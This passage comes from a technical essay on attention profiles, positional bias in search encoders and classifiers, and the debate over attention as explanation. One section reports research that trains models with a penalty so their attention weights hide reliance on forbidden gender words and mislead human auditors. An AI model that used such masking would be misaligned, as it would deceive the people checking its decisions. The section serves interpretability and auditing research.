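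A document vector that resembles all its articles equally isn't necessarily better for search. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, a follow-up by the same group, tested the method on 25,775 questions about the beginning, middle or end of web passages. The table gives mGTE's ranking scores, out of 100, by the location of the answer:

| Change to the attention | Beginning | Middle | End | PSI |
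|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 | 0.171 |
| Last layer evened out | 85.7 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 0.130 |
| Last six layers evened out | 79.4 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 0.068 |
| Same, pooling token's own share kept | 82.9 | 81.9 | 76.9 | 0.072 |
| Same, at half strength | 85.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 0.124 |
| No change, but chunks encoded separately and averaged | 76.9 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 0.053 |

Evening out six layers, as in the original method, lowered scores on early answers by 7.8 points and raised scores on late ones by only 2.0. In BGE-M3, another search encoder, evening out the last half of the layers lowered scores on early answers by 13.4 points and raised scores on late ones by 4.8.

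Some of this damage came from reducing the pooling token's attention to itself, which is unrelated to position. In mGTE's middle layers, 80–89% of the pooling token's attention goes to itself. With six blocks, the original method cuts that share to 17%, which multiplies the weights on the text by about 5.6. The follow-up therefore leaves that share unchanged and evens out the rest. In the example above, the token keeps its 0.40 and each block of text gets 0.20. For mGTE, this reduced the loss on early answers to 4.3 points and raised the gain on late ones to 4.7.

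BGE-M3 still lost 11.5 points on early answers with this version. With weights halfway between the original and even ones, the loss on early answers was 2.2 points and the gain on late answers was 3.6. A single setting, chosen on these English questions, lowered the PSI in all 16 comparisons on a ten-language benchmark, by up to 43%, and left general search quality almost unchanged. It adds 6–9% to document encoding time, while the original code more than doubled it.

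The row for the last layer matters most for anyone reading profiles. Evening out that layer makes its block profile flat by construction, but the PSI fell only from 0.171 to 0.130. Some of the remaining PSI probably reflects harder questions about the endings, because encoding the chunks separately removes their position and still leaves a PSI of 0.053. If 0.053 is the floor, evening out the last layer removed about a third of the avoidable gap, and evening out six layers removed nearly nine tenths. A developer who plotted only mGTE's last layer after the last-layer correction would have seen no positional preference, even though most of it remained in the model.

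### Captions that open with a summary

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* compares attention with behaviour in Long-CLIP, a model that matches images with captions of up to 248 tokens. Its text encoder is also a search encoder, but it processes the caption from left to right and pools the last token. The profile shows the last token's attention logits in the last layer, averaged over captions of about 140 tokens. It peaks within the first ten positions and then declines steadily. The attention weights after the softmax also decline, so the shape doesn't depend on whether logits or weights are plotted.

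Captions in this collection open with a one-sentence summary of the image, about 25 tokens long. When the summary was swapped with the fourth sentence, the share of captions for which Long-CLIP ranked the right image first fell by 9.7 percentage points. When the summary was removed, the share fell by 17.1 points. Removal also deletes information, so only the swap tests position. But the swap puts details before the overview, an order that was rare in Long-CLIP's training data.

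Adding text to the start of each caption avoids both problems, because it deletes nothing and keeps the sentences in order. The researchers put one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of each caption, and accuracy fell in all four of the original short-caption models they tried. It fell most in the two SigLIP models, which have no causal mask, so the mask can't be the whole explanation.

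*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* confirmed Long-CLIP's preference for early text without using attention. The researchers cut each caption into six segments, kept one, and replaced the others with padding. Moving the first segment to last place reduced accuracy from 0.581 to 0.278. When they retrained the model on captions with shuffled sentences, accuracy still fell from 0.581 to 0.382. Informative openings in the long captions therefore explain only some of the preference. The rest may come from the original CLIP, which also favoured early text.

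### After retraining

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* also retrained the encoder so that it could not rely on the summary. The training paired each full caption with a second version that left out the summary and had randomly chosen sentences in random order, with padding in front. This has the same aim as balanced training but doesn't require labels for where the evidence is. The new model, DeBias-CLIP, had a much flatter attention profile, and the swap lowered its score by 3.5 points, compared with 9.7 before. It also ranked images more accurately on the original captions, mainly because the second versions used in training left out the summary.

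Among three models, those with steeper attention profiles also lost more points after the swap, as expected. Attention fell most steeply with position in Long-CLIP, less steeply in the competing model SmartCLIP, and hardly at all in DeBias-CLIP. The larger versions of these models lost 8.7, 6.9 and 2.0 points respectively. Three is a small sample, however, and the models differ in more than their attention.

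Even after the retraining, the earliest positions in DeBias-CLIP had the highest logits on average. This could be an effect of position or of the summary there, so the researchers plotted the attention again with the first and fourth sentences swapped. Early positions still had higher logits, although they now held a detail, and logits rose by about 0.2 at the summary's new position. In the softmax, an increase of 0.2 multiplies a token's weight by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. Both position and content therefore contributed to the peak in the ordinary profile.

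Another result is harder to explain by the last token's attention. A version of Long-CLIP trained to average all final token vectors, as jina-v3 does, lost 11.0 points from the swap, while the version that pools the last token lost 10.4. As in jina-v3, the preference must already have been present in the token vectors.

The behavioural results in these comparisons are uncertain too. In the swap test, TULIP, a caption model with rotary encoding, lost 7.3 points and Long-CLIP lost 8.7. In the padding test, moving the first segment back by two places cut TULIP's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.065, while a smaller Long-CLIP fell only from 0.582 to 0.485. TULIP therefore looks slightly less sensitive to position than Long-CLIP in the swap test and far more sensitive in the padding test. I would trust the swap test more as a guide to ordinary captions, because a caption that is mostly padding is unlike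 anything in normal use.

### From search encoders to classifiers

In mGTE and Long-CLIP, front-loaded attention went together with a bias towards early text, and the interventions that flattened the attention also weakened the bias. These cases support using an attention profile as a first sign of which end of the text a model is biased towards, but not using the height of the peak to estimate how strong the bias is.

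These studies also don't show how often unbiased models have front-loaded profiles, which a developer would need to know to interpret such a profile. The researchers mostly examined attention to explain a bias they had already found or built into the training data. Suppose 90% of models with a positional preference have a front-loaded profile, and 60% of models without the preference also have one because of attention sinks. Seeing the profile would then multiply the odds of a preference by only 1.5. If just 10% of the unbiased models had it, the odds would rise ninefold. Nobody has measured the real percentages for text classifiers.

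Other profiles have the same weakness. *PosIR* used gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each token affects the relevance score, and found a spike at the last position. The researchers suspect that last-token pooling produces it, but say that establishing a cause would require removing and moving tokens.

Results from search encoders may not carry over to classifiers, because the training task can affect how strongly a model favors certain positions. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* compared two image networks of the same design, ResNet-50, by moving one strip of each image while masking the rest. The network trained only to classify images was about equally accurate wherever the strip was, while the one trained to match images with captions did clearly better when the strip was at the beginning or end. The comparison didn't test text models, but it shows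 that the same design can have a strong positional preference after one kind of training and little after another.

The behaviour of text classifiers alone gives good evidence of positional preference. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large. Its input starts with a question and the possible answers, each with its own pooling token, and the text comes last. Laya chose the right answer about 60% of the time when the evidence came at the start of the text, but 38% of the time when 100 tokens of office boilerplate came first. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 36%. The evidence was within the input limit, so truncation did not cause the drop.

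Khan and T didn't measure attention, but an attention profile could help explain the drop in accuracy they found. In ModernBERT's windowed layers, the answers' pooling tokens can usually attend to evidence at the start of the text, but not to evidence after 100 tokens of boilerplate. The windows can't fully explain the drop, since fine-tuning on long documents raised accuracy on evidence within the limit to 68% without changing the windows. That gain disappeared when the filler came from other classification tasks, which suggests that the model had partly learned to ignore boilerplate. Plotting the pooling tokens' attention in the full-attention layers before and after fine-tuning would show whether they had started to attend more to the evidence.

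## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

When researchers evened out mGTE's attention, its document vectors changed, so the attention profile described something that encoder used. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how often attention weights are informative in this way. The dispute began with heatmaps for single predictions, and nearly all the early experiments used small recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. Their results therefore don't apply directly to transformers or to attention averaged over thousands of articles.

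### The classifiers in the early experiments

The typical model in these experiments is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards. It produces a hidden vector $h_t$ for each word, which can contain information from anywhere in the text. A single attention head gives each vector a weight, and the classifier computes the probability of the positive label from the weighted average:

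$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t .$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The number $s_t$ is the score the text would get if word $t$ received all the attention. Each word has only one attention weight, so nobody has to choose which layers or heads to average.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

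In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain predictions. Words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained BiLSTMs on seven two-class datasets, including film reviews, news and hospital records, and also on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

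For the first condition, they compared the weights with two measures of importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset:

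| Dataset | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Separate words: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News, business or world | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups, hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

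A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its values are much higher, which suggests that most of the disagreement arises because the BiLSTM mixes information between words.

One objection is that most words in a long text hardly matter, and their arbitrary ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept that this is possible, but reply that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet those two measures usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the paper convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to it.

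A more serious objection is that gradients aren't a ground truth either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features, cites a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That comparison used Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher than Kendall's τ on the same data. Attention's disagreement with gradients on film reviews is therefore not unusually large. The near-zero correlations for hockey and baseball are harder to explain this way.

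### Other weights, same prediction

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept a text's hidden vectors and shuffled its attention weights 100 times. In many texts the median change in the output was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

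Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. Many texts had alternative weights whose JSD from the originals was close to this maximum. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling the weights often changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words reliably indicate diabetes, so moving attention away from them removes the evidence.

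Alternative weights are easy to find because the prediction $\hat{y}$ depends only on the weighted average of the scores $s_t$. New weights preserve the prediction if they sum to 1 and give the same average. These are only two conditions on the 179 weights in a typical film review. The BiLSTM makes the search even easier by mixing evidence across words. If it spreads the evidence so evenly that three words have scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. If the scores were 6, 0 and 0, equal weights would give 0.88, but putting all the weight on the second word would give 0.50.

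Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. If an article mentions both a goalkeeper and a striker, either is a sufficient reason for the label "sport", so a heatmap that highlights only one of them can still be correct.

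Jain and Wallace mention both points among the limits of their work, but they maintain that a model should highlight all plausible explanations. The argument about multiple explanations also fails for the text with scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. The prediction for that text hardly depends on the weights, so the heatmap explains very little about it.

### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for deciding when attention weights are informative, and applied them to six of the two-class datasets.

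Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained BiLSTMs with attention weights fixed at equal values. If these models did as well as the originals, the task did not need attention. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, because we can't learn much about a model's predictions from attention it doesn't need. This matters for the newspaper, since AG News is the dataset most like its archive. Bastings and Filippova likewise cite evidence that random weights barely affect text classification, while equal weights substantially harm machine translation.

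The next test was to train the same model from eight random starting points and compare the attention weights. The weights changed surprisingly little on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They varied widely on hospital records without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights for those records are less remarkable.

For the remaining two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter used a trained adversary and a word-only model. The adversary was a new BiLSTM that they trained to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

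$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart their weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Unlike the search for each text, this produces a single model that has to compute all its own weights.

The word-only model processed each word separately, so no word's vector contained information from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed attention weights on it from outside to test whether those weights identified useful words. The table gives F1 scores, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversary:

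| Model and source of its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-only, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-only, its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-only, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
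| Word-only, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-only model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly in the word-only model on every dataset except anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training produces attention weights that carry meaningful information about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily fake this information.

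On IMDB, however, the adversary predicted as well as the original while its weights differed by a JSD of 0.615. On diabetes, a milder adversary also made nearly the same predictions as the original, with an F1 of 0.775 and a JSD of 0.409. These results support a more careful version of Jain and Wallace's claim, that a model with misleading attention can make nearly the same predictions. But keeping the predictions was harder than Jain and Wallace's separate searches had suggested.

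The word-only test also measures whether the weights pick out words that are informative about the label, which is narrower than faithfulness. Weights can do well on the test even if the BiLSTM based its prediction on other words, or on the same information stored elsewhere.

### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether the weights rank the attention layer's hidden input vectors by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted ratings for film, product and business reviews, with five or ten classes. Some models attended to all words at once, while others first computed a vector for each sentence and then attended to the sentences.

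To remove a vector, Serrano and Smith (2019) set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the top-weighted vector usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models that attend to sentences, 84–90% of documents kept the same predicted class after either removal, even though the documents usually had ten or fewer sentences.

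Redundant evidence could explain this without any fault in the attention weights. If three sentences each show that a question is about sport, removing one doesn't change the prediction. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing vectors, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. If a ranking captures importance, few removals should be enough to change the class. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

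Ranking by attention often did better than ranking at random but clearly worse than ranking by gradient. In each of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Many decisions changed only after most of the vectors were removed, including in models that attended to hundreds of words. In those cases, the few bright cells in a heatmap were not enough to account for the decision.

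The results depended heavily on how far the encoder spreads information between words. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which each word's vector draws on only two neighbours on either side, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, they changed after far fewer still, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did or better. As in Jain and Wallace's results, much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's title.

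### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also trained models to produce misleading weights, but with a more specific aim than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary. They marked certain words as forbidden and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in F} \alpha_t\Big),$$

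where $F$ is the set of forbidden words. The penalty is zero when those words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. It does not penalise using the words in some other way.

One of their tasks was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a strong clue, and they forbade attention to gender words such as "she" and "Mr". With $\lambda = 1$ they obtained these results:

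| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy before penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on gender words before penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on word vectors | 93.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 1.3% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 50.3% | under 0.01% |
| BERT, mean over heads | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | under 0.001% |

The models remained more accurate than they could be without gender words, so they were still using those words. This is clearer in a second task, whose labels came directly from the pronouns in each biography. The BiLSTM scored 63.3% without the pronouns and 100% with them, even after the penalty had removed practically all attention from them. Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the highest weight from any head, in case an auditor checks the heads one by one, and BERT's accuracy again hardly changed. The penalty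 reduced accuracy more on a sentiment task, where the BiLSTM fell from 76.9% to 61.0%.

Three graduate students examined highlighted biographies from the occupation models. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the penalised weights. They rated the penalised highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the originals. The adversarial weights of Wiegreffe and Pinter received 1.00, because they often highlighted a single uninformative word.

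The penalised models used the forbidden words in at least two ways. The BiLSTM passed information from these words to neighbouring vectors before the attention layer, so it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly when Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training. The model without an encoder could not pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which affected its predictions even when multiplied by a tiny weight.

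### Why attention often ends up on useful words

An obvious objection to Pruthi and colleagues is that the newspaper would never train its classifier with such a penalty. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* why ordinary training often produces more informative weights, even though no term in the loss rewards them.

They divide training into two stages. At first the attention weights are nearly equal, and the classifier learns which words occur with which label. A word that is common in sports articles gets a high score $s_t$ for "sport". Attention then follows the scores. Differentiating the text's total score with respect to the attention logit $e_t$ shows how:

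$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_t}\sum_l \alpha_l s_l = \alpha_t\,(s_t - \bar{s}), \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_l \alpha_l s_l .$$

If the correct label is "sport", training raises the total score, so it raises the attention logits of words that score above the average and lowers the rest. If three words have scores of 3, 0 and 0 and equal attention weights, the average is 1 and the three derivatives are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, so the word that already predicts the label gains attention.

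To test this, Snell and colleagues trained one model normally and another with its attention weights fixed to be equal. They then checked whether the word with the most attention in the normal model was among the top 5% of words by score in the other model. This was true for 53% of IMDB reviews, 39% of AG News texts and 65% of 20 Newsgroups texts, compared with 5–6% by chance. The account therefore explains a tendency that has many exceptions.

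The same process could produce a positional shortcut. If most label words in the training articles occur near the top, the vectors there have high scores, and training raises their attention logits. If those vectors also contain information about position, the head can learn to favour the position itself.

Snell and colleagues also found a case where the account fails. They trained a recurrent model on 40-word sequences, half of them positive. Each positive sequence contained one keyword at a random position. Early in training with equal weights, the keyword's vector had the highest score. After long training, the last vector in the sequence had the highest score, and the keyword's vector scored no higher than average. An attention head that followed the scores at that stage would give the most weight to the end of every text, wherever the keyword was.

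### Gradients and erasure instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova argue that developers should mostly stop using attention to find important words. A developer who wants to know which inputs a prediction depended on can use saliency methods, which exist for that purpose. One of them multiplies a word's input vector $x_t$ by the gradient of the class score $f_c$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} f_c \cdot x_t .$$

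The gradient alone measures only how sensitive the prediction is to the input, while the gradient multiplied by the input estimates how much the actual word contributed. Unlike an attention weight, this product takes account of the whole computation from input to output. It requires an extra backward pass through the network, but that is little enough computation that saving it is not a strong reason to use attention instead.

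Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, support this advice with exact mathematics for a simple classifier. Their model has one layer, several heads and a linear output that uses only the [CLS] token. For a single head, the gradient with respect to a word's input vector is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t \left( W_v^{\top} w + \frac{s_t - \bar{s}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_k^{\top} q \right),$$

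where $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the value and key vectors, $q$ is the [CLS] query, $w$ is the output layer, and $s_t = w \cdot v_t$ is the score of the word's value vector. The first term describes how a change to the word alters what the head copies, and the second how it alters the attention.

The expression is proportional to $\alpha_t$, which explains why attention and gradients correlate in simple models. A word with almost no attention also has almost no gradient, unless the other terms in the expression are very large, as with the long vectors in Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model. But a word with a large weight can still add nothing directly to the class score if its $s_t$ is zero.

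Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For one head and a long text without repeated words, the importance that LIME gives to word $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t s_t - \alpha'_t s'_t\right),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and score of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.4 and a score of −2, and the placeholder would have a weight of 0.1 and a score of 0.5. LIME gives the word an importance of about −1.3, which correctly shows that it counts against the label. The attention weight of 0.4 has no sign and cannot show this.

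Saliency methods also have problems. Bastings and Filippova warn that deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the text is odd. Sarpong and Commey add that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what should replace an absent feature. Gradients are tied more closely to the output than attention weights are, but a developer who switches to them still has to check the results.

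### Where recent work leaves the dispute

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and take the middle position that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses about a model, but researchers must confirm them by changing the model and measuring the effect. Two recent experiments tested averaged attention this way, so they are more relevant to a profile than the disputes over single heatmaps.

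Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a detector of fake speech. In one branch of the model, six groups of acoustic features attend to 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. Won averaged the attention over heads and found it stable when resampling the data, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Won then removed each layer from the attention in turn and measured how much the detector's error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28.

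With only 13 layers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in magnitude to stand out from chance, so the negative value is best interpreted as no clear relation. Another of Won's results may explain the contrast. Removing the entire attention branch raised the error rate for replayed recordings by 0.76 percentage points but lowered it for synthetic speech by 0.67 points. The attention was informative only for replayed recordings, where the branch helped the detector, much as one would expect from Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with equal weights.

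Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention over all layers and heads in several language models, grouping it by the distance between tokens instead of by absolute position. Attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. The steepness of this fall did not predict how well a model could retrieve a fact from earlier in the text. Raising the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation increased attention to those tokens by 16–24% but did not improve predictions overall. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is mostly descriptive.

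Their conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they moved attention only between kinds of words. In mGTE, moving attention between parts of a text did weaken the bias. Whether average attention affects the model's output seems to depend on the model and on which weights change.

### From one prediction to a whole classifier

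Most of these experiments test claims about single predictions, such as "the classifier filed this article under sport because of its first paragraph". An attention profile instead describes the trained classifier's attention across many articles. If the first block gets 1.75 times its uniform share over ten thousand articles, no alternative set of weights can make that untrue. The dispute is over whether it also shows that the classifier's labels depend too much on openings.

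The argument that other weights could have given the same output is much weaker here. Jain and Wallace's search could choose new weights for each article separately, while a profile describes the weights that one trained model computed for all of them. It also matters little that someone could train another classifier with the same accuracy and a flatter profile, because a developer wants to know what this one does.

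A related objection does apply here. If very different weights would produce the same labels, the attention profile may describe something that has little effect on the labels. The developer can check this by evening out the attention over blocks, as in the mGTE experiments, and counting how many labels change. If only 1% change, a peak in the altered layers probably matters little for the label, though the positional preference could still come from elsewhere in the network. If many change, the result is harder to interpret, because the classifier was not trained with such weights and may be making errors unrelated to position.

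Serrano and Smith found that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Averaging over many articles reduces this problem, but only if the noise is unrelated to position. Suppose the attention on an article's opening equals the opening's true influence plus an error that varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 10,000 articles, the average error shrinks to about 0.002. If every opening also receives an extra 0.15 for a reason unrelated to its influence, such as an attention sink, averaging does not remove any of that 0.15. Won's map shows that an average can be almost perfectly repeatable and still fail to predict importance.

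Grouping words into blocks corrects for some of the mixing. If an encoder moves information from a pronoun to the next word, a heatmap highlights the wrong word, but a profile with 50-token blocks usually still highlights the right block. Blocks don't help when information moves further, as in Snell and colleagues' example, where the last vector came to represent a keyword from anywhere in the text.

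Averaging also makes the missing sign a bigger problem. The football opening in the bankruptcy article pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, "sport", while the opening in most other articles pushes it towards the correct desk. Both kinds of opening raise the first bar of the profile by the same amount, so its height can't show whether attention to openings improves the classifier or damages it. A developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice could instead average gradient × input by block, separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

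A classifier can also rely on a position without its attention weights showing it. In the sentiment task of Pruthi and colleagues, each text was a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. All the evidence for the label was in the review, which made up 45.5% of the words. The penalty cut the average share of attention that BERT's [CLS] token gave to the review from 59% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.6%. Without the review, accuracy was 50.4%. A profile of the penalised weights by position would have suggested that BERT ignored the start of each text, although it depended on it almost completely.

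In this experiment, Pruthi and colleagues had also blocked the review's words from exchanging information with the Wikipedia sentence. BERT must have continued to use the review through attention that the penalty did not cover, or through very small weights on long vectors. An ordinary classifier has no such block, so information from the opening can also reach the label through later words. Low attention to the opening is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on it, even when nobody has tried to hide that reliance. If a seller offers the newspaper a flat attention profile as proof that a classifier gives late evidence fair weight, the newspaper should ask to run its own rearranged articles through the model.

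## What averaged attention leaves out in a deep transformer

Most of the classifiers in the dispute over attention as an explanation had one attention layer, while the smaller BERT model has 12. In a deep network, not every attention weight refers to a word in the article, and some heads affect the label more than others. An attention profile loses these differences because it averages the weights over layers and heads.

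### Vectors that already mix many tokens

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of a token remains in BERT's hidden vector at the same position. For each vector, they calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token and expressed each response as a share of the total. After the first layer, the median share for a vector's own token was 30.6%. It fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. By the last two layers, 30% of the vectors responded more strongly to some other token than to their own.

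A profile sums the attention each position receives across heads and layers. Brunner and colleagues list this among the practices that assume, without testing it, that a vector still represents the word at its position.

Some of their other results are more reassuring. Most of the outside content came from nearby tokens, and grouping tokens into blocks corrects for that kind of mixing. The original token could also be recovered from 93% of the last-layer vectors, even though it supplied little of their content. But the texts averaged only 58 tokens, distant tokens gained influence in the deeper layers, and [CLS] did not follow the local pattern. The results therefore can't show how far information travels in a 900-token article.

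### Multiplying attention across layers

Attention rollout is a way of tracing the weights back to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one grid $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$, and multiply the results across all $L$ layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)} .$$

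The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own vector. The pooling token's row of $R$ contains a share for every input token, and the shares sum to 1.

Take a two-layer classifier and a text with just an opening word and a closing word. These are the attention weights:

| Attention from | To [CLS] | To the opening word | To the closing word |
|---|---|---|---|
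| [CLS], first layer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Opening word, first layer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Closing word, first layer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| [CLS], second layer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the second layer, [CLS] attends mostly to the closing word, but that word's vector has already copied content from the opening word. After mixing with the identity matrix, the second-layer row for [CLS] becomes 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first-layer weights on the opening word become 0.15, 0.9 and 0.4. The opening word's share is therefore

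$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.30 .$$

The closing word gets 0.26 and [CLS] keeps 0.44. Without [CLS], the opening word has 54% of the total, whereas averaging the two [CLS] rows gives it only 36%. Rollout reverses the conclusion, but the reversal depends on how much of each layer's output comes from attention and how much from the residual connection:

| Method | Opening word | Closing word |
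|---|---|---|
| Average of the two [CLS] rows | 36% | 64% |
| Rollout, attention supplies all of each layer's output | 83% | 17% |
| Rollout, attention supplies half | 54% | 46% |
| Rollout, attention supplies a fifth | 42% | 58% |

Rollout also counts all heads equally and treats an attention weight as the share of information that moves, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector counts in full. It leaves out the feed-forward networks too. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the hidden vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout does not distinguish between classes. The bankruptcy article would have the same rollout profile for "sport" as for "business".

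In left-to-right models, rollout favours early tokens even when attention is uniform, for the reason that *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives. Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for the positions each token can attend to. A developer could do this by running rollout again with uniform weights and dividing the first result by the second.

### How well rollout predicts influence

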